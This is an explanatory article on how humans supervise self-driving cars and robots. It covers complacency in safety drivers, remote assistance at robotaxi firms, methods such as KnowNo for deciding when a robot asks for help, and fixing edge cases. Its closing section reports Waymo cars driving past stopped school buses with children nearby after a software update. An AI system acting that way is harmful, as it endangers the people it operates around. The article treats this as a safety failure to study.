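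The argument applies most strongly when the supervisor has to act quickly. Someone who helps a robotic arm in a warehouse has time to think, even if they have half forgotten how to pack a box.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver behind the wheel was watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

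The software did not recognise that the object it had detected was a pedestrian with a bicycle, or predict where she would be when the car arrived. Koopman argues in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* that these defects are beside the point. Uber was running the car on public roads to find and fix defects, so it had to expect some, and the safety driver was there to keep them from hurting anyone. In terms of the basic relation, the failure rate was bound to be above zero, so safety depended on keeping the miss rate low.

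The driver in the crash was doing something she should not have been doing, while most of the volunteers in the experiments above were at least trying to do their job. But Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring breaks down when people have a second activity, and a phone offers one to anyone whose work is uneventful. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people who supervise automation tend to drift towards phones and other distractions, and that their minds also wander involuntarily. A company that puts one person in a quiet car for a whole shift can predict that some of its drivers will become distracted, though not which ones.

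One crash is not enough to show that Uber's cars were in the valley. That would require knowing how often the cars failed and how often other safety drivers caught the failures. The crash does show that a car can seem safer because it has a human supervisor, even when that person is not supervising it.

### Attention monitoring

Remedies for inattention could lower the miss rate at every stage, which would make the valley shallower or shift it to a different point in the car's development. Or they could keep people from watching less well as failures become rarer, which would remove the valley.

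Attention monitoring mostly does the first. A camera system that detected the Tempe driver looking at her phone and slowed the car might well have prevented that death. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or taking a call, until the car beeped and then switched the automation off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally turning the system off.

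But these systems monitor eyes and hands, and the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' study had their eyes on the obstacle. Koopman wants monitoring to develop into "attention management", where the car helps the driver stay engaged and won't run the automation for someone who isn't. The Volvo data give this some support. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, an earlier analysis found that drivers who looked at the road less, stared at its centre or reacted slowly to reminders were more likely to crash later. A car could detect those patterns and hand back the driving before anything went wrong. It would still miss some people, since about 30% of those who crashed had not shown the most common pattern, looking at the road too little.

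### Planted test faults

If people watch badly because failures are rare, a company could make failures seem more common. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where systems project fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot a fake learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The systems' main purpose is to train and assess staff.

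*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of the real displays. Scattering 50 planted targets among 250 real displays raised the share of real targets found without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people, the share found rose from 68% to about 76%, so misses fell by roughly a quarter.

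In another experiment, Becker and colleagues had 160 people search for two letters and varied how often they planted each one as a target. The more often they planted a letter, the better people became at finding it. People got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that this was because people looked first at items that resembled the planted target, not because they searched more thoroughly overall.

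A serious limitation of planting faults in deployed AI systems is that a company can plant only the ones it has thought of, which leaves out many edge cases. If a car runs stop signs in tests, drivers may learn to expect and catch that error without getting better at noticing when the car has mistaken a bicycle for something else.

Planting faults is also harder in some jobs than others. A company can easily slip a known bad pick into a queue of warehouse images. Making a real car swerve towards a cyclist to test its driver would be indefensible, so road tests have to use a simulator, a closed track or a harmless signal on a screen. These may not teach drivers to expect real errors. False alarms are another concern. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in them, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, which used bursts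 of frequent targets, improved detection but also produced more false alarms. On a busy road, a driver who brakes for a false alarm can be hit from behind.

Planted faults may not be enough even where they work as well as they did in the laboratory. Cutting the 20% miss rate in the illustrative example by a quarter would reduce harmful failures from one per 50,000 miles to about one per 67,000, but the car would still be more dangerous than it was at the early stage.

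### Short shifts and two-person crews

Short shifts help with fatigue, but the experiments suggest that shifts would have to be very short to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues saw detection fall after about 20 minutes, and the Volvo drivers crashed after 30. A safety driver also still remembers months of uneventful driving after a break, and Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience across separate sessions.

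Close attention could be required only when there is little time to react. A reader's comment on Koopman's article gives the example of pilots, who usually have a few seconds to react but monitor more actively during phases such as automated landing, when they don't. Something similar could work for a car at a difficult junction, but only if the company knows in advance where the car is likely to fail.

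Adding a second person could help more than planting faults, but the benefit depends on how often both people miss the same failures. If each supervisor independently misses 20% of failures, both will miss only 4%. In the illustrative example, this gives one harmful failure per 250,000 miles, and the valley disappears. But two people with the same training on the same smooth ride will probably relax together. If the second person catches only a quarter of what the first one misses, the result is no better than with planted faults.

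Laboratory findings are mixed on whether a second observer reduces misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that pairs missed fewer targets than people working alone in a mammogram task, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that a second searcher did not help. Dividing the work may be better than duplicating it. Misses fell when Menneer and colleagues gave each observer a different type of target to look for. In a test car, one person might watch the road while the other checks the software's detections on a screen. Uber had used two-person crews but switched to a single operator a few months before the Tempe crash. A second person would very likely have noticed that the operator was watching television, but might not have seen the pedestrian in time.

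The obvious objection to putting two people in each car is cost. Makers want fewer supervisors, and the second person is most needed just when the software has begun to look good enough to reduce their number. But the second salary is a temporary expense, and it matters far less than a death.

### Changing the job

None of these remedies reliably removes the valley, because they all leave a person watching a machine that nearly always works. A team at Delft University of Technology that included de Winter thought humans were probably inadequate for that job and studied reversing the roles. The person drives, and the software takes control only when an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted. The team compared versions of this design with ordinary supervision of automation in a driving simulator study of 91 people. One idea was to leave the backup unannounced so that drivers would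 not come to rely on it.

The reversal deals with Bainbridge's objections as well as the low-prevalence effect, because someone who is driving all the time keeps their skill and has no long uneventful stretches in which to relax. It suits private cars, whose owners are at the wheel anyway, but is useless for robotaxis and delivery robots, which exist so that nobody has to drive. For those, the person can stop watching only if the device reliably detects its own problems and alerts someone, or if its maker can prove that it is safe without supervision.

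## How a device asks for help and what happens next

Robotaxi companies already rely on their cars to request help instead of watching them continuously. Waymo explained its process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, and the other six companies he wrote to described variations on it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a removal lorry is blocking a Waymo car's lane. The software classifies the scene as ambiguous and sends a request to a remote agent. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed without help.

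The car keeps control while it waits for an answer, driving on or slowing down according to what its sensors detect. A lorry blocking its lane may pull away, or the oncoming lane may clear. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers, so the number of requests overstates how often people influence the driving. That number still matters for staffing, because an agent may have already started studying the scene when the car resolves the request.

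Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before anyone helps them. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine specialists to lay out the steps of a remote operation, and three of the four who worked on remote assistance had the vehicle perform a safe stop at this stage. Waymo's approach of having the car ask for help while it is still driving keeps traffic moving, but it only works if the car detects the problem early enough.

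The car then sends the agent a view of the scene and a question. Wolf and Diermeyer's specialists rated 57 kinds of information that a screen might show. For when a person is assisting, they gave the highest ratings to live camera video, the vehicle's speed, and a display of who is in control and how, but saw no use for the oil level.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *FleetAgent* that about 25 megabytes of raw camera images took 0.8 to 1 second to cross a public 5G network, while a 40-kilobyte list of lane markings, detected objects and the car's planned path took 0.08 to 0.2 seconds. Compressing the video would narrow the gap. The list can't replace the video, though, because it contains only what the software has detected, and the agent may need to see something the software missed.

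Waymo's system passes each request to an available agent certified for that type of task. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car, while others need the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. Collisions go to a senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, which also talks to police and passengers. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers.

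In the case of the blocked lane, the agent might draw a path around the lorry. The car then compares the suggested path with what its sensors show at that moment. In a video that Waymo published in 2024, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. May Mobility's software can adjust a suggestion as well as accept or refuse it.

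If the car accepts the advice, it carries out the manoeuvre itself. If it rejects the advice, the agent can suggest something else. If the connection fails, a Waymo car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, while a Motional car moves to a safe position or stays in one.

A field crew is the last resort. The crew has to travel to the car, which may be blocking a lane in the meantime. Waymo's Event Response Team also arranges towing.

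### Choosing when to ask

Software can score how uncertain a decision is, and the device asks for help when the score is above a threshold that engineers choose. Lowering the threshold lets fewer errors through but sends supervisors many more requests. The illustrative figures below are for a device that makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. Each request takes a supervisor two minutes.

| Threshold | Requests | Errors sent to a person | Errors let through | Supervisor time |
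|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: asks at slight doubt | 2,000 | 95 | 5 | 67 hours |
| Middle | 400 | 80 | 20 | 13 hours |
| High: asks only at strong doubt | 60 | 40 | 60 | 2 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle sends 40 more errors to a person but adds 340 requests, or between eight and nine per additional error. Lowering it again catches only 15 more errors and adds 1,600 requests, or about 107 per additional error. Whether the second reduction is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. A robotaxi company might accept 107 checks to prevent one collision, but a warehouse would not accept that many to prevent one crushed box.

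The table assumes that people always answer correctly. Suppose they get 2% of answers wrong and the device always follows them. With the low threshold, people would add 40 errors to the five that the device let through, for a total of 45. The total would be 28 with the middle threshold and about 61 with the high one. Asking very often would therefore cause more errors than asking a moderate amount, because each unnecessary question gives someone a chance to overrule a correct plan.

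The real effect could be worse, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare. At the low threshold, fewer than one request in 20 involves an actual error. An agent who has approved dozens of sound plans in a row may approve the next one too quickly.

### Calibration and KnowNo

The threshold is useful only if the device's confidence matches how often it is right. A device is well calibrated if, among all the decisions it makes with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. Large language models, which some robots use for planning, are often overconfident. A robot that is 95% confident in a wrong plan will not ask for help under any sensible threshold.

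Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help* with a planner called KnowNo. In their example, somebody tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes up to four possible next steps, and the system adds one more option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability.

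KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which options remain plausible:

1. The researchers collect 400 example situations and mark the correct option in each.
2. For each example, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a success rate of 85%, they take the score in position 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. Call this score *q*.
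4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one.

If *q* is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. When the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal one 35%, the robot keeps both and asks for help, but at 90% and 5% it keeps only the plastic bowl and acts.

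The method works because the score for a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores. It has a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of ranking in the first 341, and whenever it does, the correct option is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Ren and colleagues also tighten the cut-off slightly so that they can reuse one set of examples with 99% confidence in the result.

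A poor model makes the robot ask for help more often, but the guarantee still holds. In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and chose acceptable plans at almost the same rate with both. A simpler way of picking plausible options, tuned to produce acceptable plans at the same rate, needed help 81% of the time with PaLM 2. Ren and colleagues report that, across their experiments, KnowNo reduced human help by 10–24% compared with other methods.

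That saving is useful, but the robot still relied heavily on people. A robot arm sorting toy food over several steps asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, so one supervisor could not have covered many such arms.

The guarantee also depends on new situations resembling the 400 examples, which edge cases may not. The person must answer correctly, the model must receive an accurate description of the scene, and the arm must be able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were acceptable, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The 85% is an average, so a robot could meet it while failing at nearly every instruction of some rare type.

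### Newer ways of deciding when to ask

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, addressed KnowNo's assumption that the arm can carry out any plan. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a model compare the results with the instruction. If one result fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks the user which one they want. If the only option left is "none of the above", it asks a person to guide the arm and later learns from the correction.

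The robot had to put a cup in a bin and a block in a hole. With Yuan and colleagues' method, which uses spoken questions, people intervened on average in 6% of the steps in the cup task and 5% in the block task. When a person watched the robot and decided when to step in, the figures were 10% and 6%. When the robot asked for help because several versions of its control software disagreed, they were 16% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as one step, which favours their method. The method barely reduced interventions in the block task compared with a human watcher, but nobody had to keep watching the robot.

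They also found that a robot can ask for help too often when its model is prompted to reason step by step before giving its probabilities. The model treated almost everything as ambiguous, and in some tests the robot asked for clarification nearly every time. The robot did better when the model first listed what the user might have meant.

Another difficulty is that a robot acts continuously, so a small error may not matter until several movements later. *INSIGHT* (2025) found that a basic form of conformal prediction was not enough for these robots, and that a model trained on how uncertainty changes over time was better at deciding when to call for help.

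Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking for help by counting failures of whole tasks. Their software predicts how far each of the robot's planned actions differs from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds the threshold. They run the robot through practice tasks at many thresholds, keep those with so few failures that a true failure rate above the target is very unlikely, and pick the one at which the robot asks least often. A robot with a true failure rate of 10%, for example, would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tasks without a failure.

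In simulation, one robot model completed 62.8% of tasks without help. When it asked an expert for help with 49% of its decisions, chosen at random, it completed 65.5%. When it asked equally often, but at moments when the software predicted a large error, it completed 72.0%. Choosing when to ask therefore added 6.5 percentage points, more than twice the 2.7 points gained from random help. Across three robot models and four groups of tasks, the error-prediction method reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 cases.

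The expert in these tests was another program, and no company could afford a person to answer half of a robot's decisions. Liu and colleagues also let the robot store the expert's corrections and consult them later, after which it succeeded more often and asked for help less. But each batch of corrections changed the robot's behaviour and its uncertainty scores, so they had to reset the threshold using new tests. This is the more practical lesson for fleets, because a company that updates its cars without retesting may be using a threshold that suited the previous version.

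None of the seven companies explained in its letter to Markey how it sets its threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them uses methods like these.

### Advice, nudges and remote driving

The companies differ in how much they let remote staff move a vehicle. At Aurora, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro, a self-driving software company, remote staff can only give advice. Waymo also lets them slowly nudge a stopped car, and Tesla permits remote driving. The delays in the table are one-way transmission times, mostly from follow-up answers to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and don't include the time a person takes to think.

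| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Advise | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Motional | Advise | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Waymo | Advise, or nudge a stopped car at 2 mph | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |

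Delay matters more for driving because a remote driver sees the road late and each correction reaches the car late. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, half a second passes between an event on the road and the car's response, even if the driver reacts instantly. In that time, a car covers about 45 centimetres at 2 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 6.7 metres at 30 mph. A driver who cannot immediately see the effect of turning the wheel may also turn it too far and have to correct the mistake.

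An adviser takes seconds to answer, so another tenth of a second makes little difference if the answer is still true when it reaches the car. "That object is an empty bag" will be, but "the junction is clear" may not be. The car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but it is less able to check an answer about what something means, as the school bus case in Austin showed.

Waymo uses its nudge only to get a stopped car off a fast road, while Tesla's last-resort driving is not limited to one kind of road. Tesla's letter gives a 2 mph limit for taking over, but elsewhere it says direct control can begin only when the car is stationary, which is slightly stricter. Tesla's system also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

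Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services. That is a benefit if the car is blocking an ambulance. A company whose remote staff can only advise the car has to wait for a crew if the software cannot find a path it classifies as safe.

But remote driving also lets a person cause a crash directly. *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026) describes the collision that Tesla's crash reports attribute to a remote operator, who steered a Model Y into a tree stump. 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese finance site, adds that the operator was trying to get the car out of a dead end in Houston at 2 mph and that nobody was hurt. The low speed probably limited the damage.

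### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

Markey's office accuses the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", mainly because the companies won't disclose how often their vehicles request help. Waymo replies that requests per mile have fallen significantly and that the figures are trade secrets. May Mobility says that companies count requests differently, so comparing their figures could be misleading.

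May Mobility has a point, because a company could look more autonomous by raising the threshold at which its vehicles ask for help. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led a person to change the vehicle's plan, and the companies did not provide that figure either. It would leave out the requests that Waymo's cars resolve alone, and would be much better evidence of how far a service depends on human judgement.

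Senator Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote staff. Waymo says that physical distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network, and that its US centres have equal delays despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office answers that, by Waymo's own figures, the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer than the domestic one. The overseas link is slower, but an extra 100 milliseconds matters little when the advice takes seconds to prepare. The office is also concerned that foreign laws may protect data less well, which a faster connection would not resolve.

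Waymo's overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, since a US licence shows that someone has passed a test on American road rules. Waymo says it trains these agents in local rules, requires them to speak good English and makes all its agents recertify every six months. A test on the tasks agents do is probably more relevant than a general driving test, though Waymo could require both. The Austin case is weak evidence for the criticism, because the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

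The office has better support for its claim that practices vary between companies and that no federal standard exists. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its agents on both accuracy and handling time, which could encourage them to answer quickly when they should look again. It also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme against an industry guide, and Waymo believes it was the first company to have such an audit.

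Vehicles stop when they lose contact with their remote staff, which Markey's office sees as further evidence that the vehicles depend on people. The companies reply that a vehicle that can stop without help does not need a person to keep it safe. The two sides are describing different kinds of dependence, since a vehicle may need a person to finish its trip but not to avoid a crash. However, a stopped vehicle can also be a hazard, as when Waymo's cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco blackout. Markey has asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

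### Failures that produce no request

Every later step depends on the first, so the process cannot catch a failure the device doesn't detect, however well trained the staff or fast the connection. In the table of thresholds, five errors got through even when the device asked for help at slight doubt, because it was confident and wrong. KnowNo can fail in the same way, because when only one option remains, the robot carries it out without asking, even if it is wrong.

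A company could have a second system watch for problems without waiting for the device to ask for help. Peng and colleagues designed a monitor that receives short messages from each car, explains the car's planned path in words, and rates from 0 to 10 how urgently a person should intervene. They trained it partly on deliberately bad plans, such as speeding up behind another car. It reduced what they call the intervention failure rate by 19.9% compared with a general model that read the same scenes as text.

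Such a monitor might identify a dangerous plan that the car had rated as safe. But it took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 30 mph travels nearly 60 metres in that time. It also relies on the car's list of detected objects, so if the car failed to detect a pedestrian, the monitor could rate a plan to drive straight at them as safe.

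## What it means to solve an edge case

A supervisor who answers a device's help request solves the problem for only that device. The next device in the same situation will need the same help unless engineers have changed the system. A company that expects each supervisor to cover more devices therefore needs a way to fix the problems that supervisors handle and check whether the fixes work.

### From log to fix

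Suppose a robotaxi stops in front of a garden hose lying across the road. A human agent looks at the video, sees that the hose is harmless and tells the car to drive over it. This takes seconds, but fixing the system so that the next hose doesn't require an agent may take weeks.

Solving an edge case starts with a record of it. Aurora begins recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility told Senator Markey in a letter that it adds every proposal from an agent to the vehicle's log and creates tickets for staff to review them. A good record of the hose would include what the sensors picked up, how the software classified the hose, what the car planned to do and what the agent answered.

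Someone then groups the request with others like it. If the groups are too broad, the hose request is hard to find among thousands labeled "objects in lane". If they are too narrow, "green hose on wet road" looks like a one-off that nobody needs to fix. Engineers usually work first on the most common or most dangerous groups, so the grouping largely determines what gets fixed.

Next, the engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and check that the current software stops there too. They can then vary the scene, with a thicker hose, a darker street or a cyclist close behind. Replaying the recording has limited use because the people in it can't react when the new software drives differently from the real car, so the simulator also has to model how they would respond.

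The engineers also need a label, the correct interpretation of the scene. The agent's answer is an obvious choice, but a second person should check it. In the Austin school bus case, training on the agent's wrong answer would have taught every car the same mistake.

The fix may be a new rule or a retrained model. A rule that lets cars drive over anything less than five centimetres high would be quick to write and easy to inspect, but it would also let them drive over a hose that firefighters are using. A model retrained on both kinds of hose might learn the difference, but retraining can also change how the model behaves in situations that don't involve hoses.

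To catch that kind of damage, engineers run regression tests, which check that the new version still passes the cases that earlier versions passed. Waymo's letter describes one such test, which the company repeats for every software release to confirm that its cars reject unsafe path suggestions. The company then installs the new version on a few cars before the rest, so that a mistake the tests missed affects fewer people.

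Finally, the company has to check that the problem has become rarer. If its cars used to stop for hoses once every 100,000 miles, then without a fix it would expect three stops in 300,000 miles. The chance of seeing none by luck would be about 5%, so 300,000 miles without a stop is fairly good evidence that the fix works. Waymo's fleet, which was driving more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026, would cover that distance in about half a day, or in about ten days if only one car in twenty had the new version. A company with a handful of cars might need a year.

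### Three results that companies call "solved"

A company may call an edge case solved when the device can handle it, when the device detects it and stops safely, or when the company keeps the device away from it. These three solutions affect safety and staffing differently, as the example of a flooded road shows.

| Result | What happens at a flooded road | Help requests |
|---|---|---|
| The device handles the case | The car detects the water and finds another route | Fall |
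| The device recognises the case and stops safely | The car stops before the water and asks for help | May rise |
| The company keeps the device out of the case | The car does not run in heavy rain, or its map excludes the road | Fall, but the service shrinks |

Waymo's software could let a car on a faster road slow down and then drive into standing water, according to a recall notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. These changes made the cars safer without making them any better at dealing with water.

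Keeping a device away from situations it cannot handle is often the right first step, because it takes days instead of months. But this works only as well as the company can predict those situations. If a storm floods a street while a car is already on it, the car still has to recognise the water.

Teaching a device to recognise an edge case can make its record look worse, because failures that used to go undetected become help requests. For example, a company that teaches its cars to recognise water on the road gets more help requests, even though fewer of its cars end up in the water.

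### Motional's static obstacles

Motional's work on static obstacles is an example of the first kind of result. These obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. But Motional's letter gives only these shares, so we can't tell whether the total number of interactions involving static obstacles also fell.

Suppose that in 2022 the company had 1,000 remote interactions per 100,000 miles, 900 of them for static obstacles and 100 for everything else. If the 100 stayed the same, a 6% share for static obstacles would now mean about six interactions, and the total would be about 106. But the share would also be 6% if static obstacles still caused 900 interactions and everything else had grown to 14,100, which would bring the total to 15,000, or 15 times the 2022 figure.

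The second possibility is far-fetched, because the ratio of static obstacles to everything else fell by a factor of about 140, and other problems are unlikely to have multiplied that much on their own. Fleet growth can't explain the change either, because more cars would produce more of both. Motional very probably fixed most of its static obstacle problem, unless it moved to easier roads or changed how it classifies requests. The figures don't show whether new kinds of request offset some of the gain. For example, a car that can now change lanes around a parked lorry may need help with the merge that follows.

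### Learning from a pool of supervisors

Each intervention takes a supervisor's time, and some teach the system more than others. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a few supervisors among many robots that all run the same software and learn from every correction. DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a training method in which a person corrects the robot while it works, and the robot then learns from its existing training data plus the corrections.

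They measure success by the return on human effort:

return = (M ÷ N) × tasks completed ÷ (1 + human time)

M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. The ratio M/N makes fleets of different sizes comparable. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. In the experiments, human time is in units of 100 time steps. Suppose 10 supervisors look after 100 robots, which complete 4,000 tasks with 50,000 time steps of help. The return is 0.1 × 4,000 ÷ 501, or about 0.8. If the robots later complete as many tasks with half the help, the return doubles to about 1.6. A return that rises over time means the fleet's output is growing faster than the help it has used.

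Software scores every robot at each step, and any free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest score. In the method Hoque and colleagues propose, stuck robots score highest, followed by robots whose software is uncertain, then robots likely to get stuck soon. At the start, though, supervisors ignore stuck robots and demonstrate the task to other robots instead, because a poorly trained robot will only get stuck again.

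Hoque and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated robots with 10 supervisors for 10,000 steps. They ran separate tests with two-legged walkers, four-legged walkers, and hands turning a cube. The proposed method completed more tasks than every alternative in all three, with a return on human effort up to 8.8 times as high. But the hands dropped the cube more often than with other methods, probably because the task was too hard for them and each quick rescue gave them another chance to fail.

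The supervisors in these simulations were fully trained programs, which did not tire, assessed each robot's situation instantly and switched between robots without delay. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the new method still performed better, but by a small margin. One reason the margin was small was that people chose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block. The software learned to be uncertain between them, so it requested help even when either would have worked.

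Leaving stuck robots alone also makes more sense in a simulator than on a street, where a stuck robot may be blocking an ambulance. The more useful lesson for real fleets is that clearing the current queue as quickly as possible may not be the fastest way to shorten future queues.

Fleet-DAgger's robots learn only by copying supervisors. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a method called Recap, in which robots also learn from their own attempts. A second model estimates how close a robot is to finishing its task, and training favours the actions that brought it closer than expected. The company reported that Recap more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, and roughly halved their failures. Recap does not address how to share supervisors among robots. It also treats every human correction as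 a good one, although the wrong answer in Austin shows that this is not always safe.

### How many cases are left

No company can list the edge cases it has not yet met, but it can estimate how often it will meet them. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next intervention is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ total interventions

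If a company has logged 1,000 interventions and 120 were the only one of their type, about 12% of the next ones will be of a type it hasn't seen before. This estimate comes from imagining that each of the 1,000 had arrived last. An intervention would then have been new only if no other in the log was of the same type, which is true of 120 of them.

When engineers fix common cases, a larger share of the remaining ones are unfamiliar. Suppose they fix the types of case that caused 700 of the 1,000 interventions, all of them types that had appeared many times. The cars now need help 30% as often, but they meet new types as often as before, so the chance that the next request is of a new type rises from 12% to 40%. Supervisors will have fewer requests to answer and less experience with each type.

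The estimate depends on how staff sort the log, because dividing interventions into narrower types creates more types that have appeared only once. It also covers only recorded interventions, so it leaves out undetected failures.

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, British specialists in software safety, asked in 1996 how often a program might still fail after a long period of use and repair. They assumed that it starts with N faults and that engineers remove each fault completely the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures per hour stays hidden for t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its expected failure rate after t hours is λ × e^(−λt).

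That figure is small for a very frequent fault, which engineers will almost certainly have found, and also for a very rare one, which hardly ever matters. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t). For N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most:

N ÷ (e × t)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, this gives at most one failure per 272 hours. Engineers need to know only roughly how many faults there are, not how frequent each one is. Doubling the hours halves the bound, so progress soon slows. The same system would need nearly 37 million hours of use to bring the bound down to one failure per million hours.

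A large fleet accumulates hours quickly, but it also encounters rare faults more often. Edward Adams of IBM reported in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the software products he studied were so rare that each would cause a failure about once every 5,000 years on a single machine. Adams argued that customers gained little from installing fixes for most of these faults in advance. A fleet of 5,000 devices running around the clock would encounter each such fault about once a year. If the software had 100 such faults, the fleet would have a failure about twice a week, though any given device would be unlikely to have one in its lifetime.

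These calculations suit ordinary programs better than software that learns from data. In an ordinary program, a fault is a mistake that a programmer can find and correct. A neural network has no separate component for garden hoses, so nobody can count its faults, and retraining may only make a failure less common. Retraining may also introduce new failures, which Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions exclude. Their bound also assumes that someone notices every failure and that operating conditions stay the same. The true failure rate could exceed the bound for a robotaxi fleet that updates its software and enters new cities every few weeks.

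### The school bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update that it released on 20 August 2025 and that reached most of its fleet in mid-September. The cars had long used a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus might now calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

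The dangerous behaviour came from combining the old feature with the new predictions, and neither had to be faulty on its own. Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible, and a better prediction of what other drivers want is normally an improvement. Waymo's report does not explain why the tests before the August release missed the behaviour.

The first event that Waymo traced to this cause happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. The company found it through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a bus, drove around its front near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The regulator learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two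 million miles a week, the regulator thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. The fix made the software prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo tested it and installed it on successive groups of cars from 5 to 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known event. That is fairly quick for a repair to thousands of vehicles, but it is a long time to leave children at risk as they get on and off buses.

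On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to reassure the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Five of the 19 violations the district had counted by 20 November came after that letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

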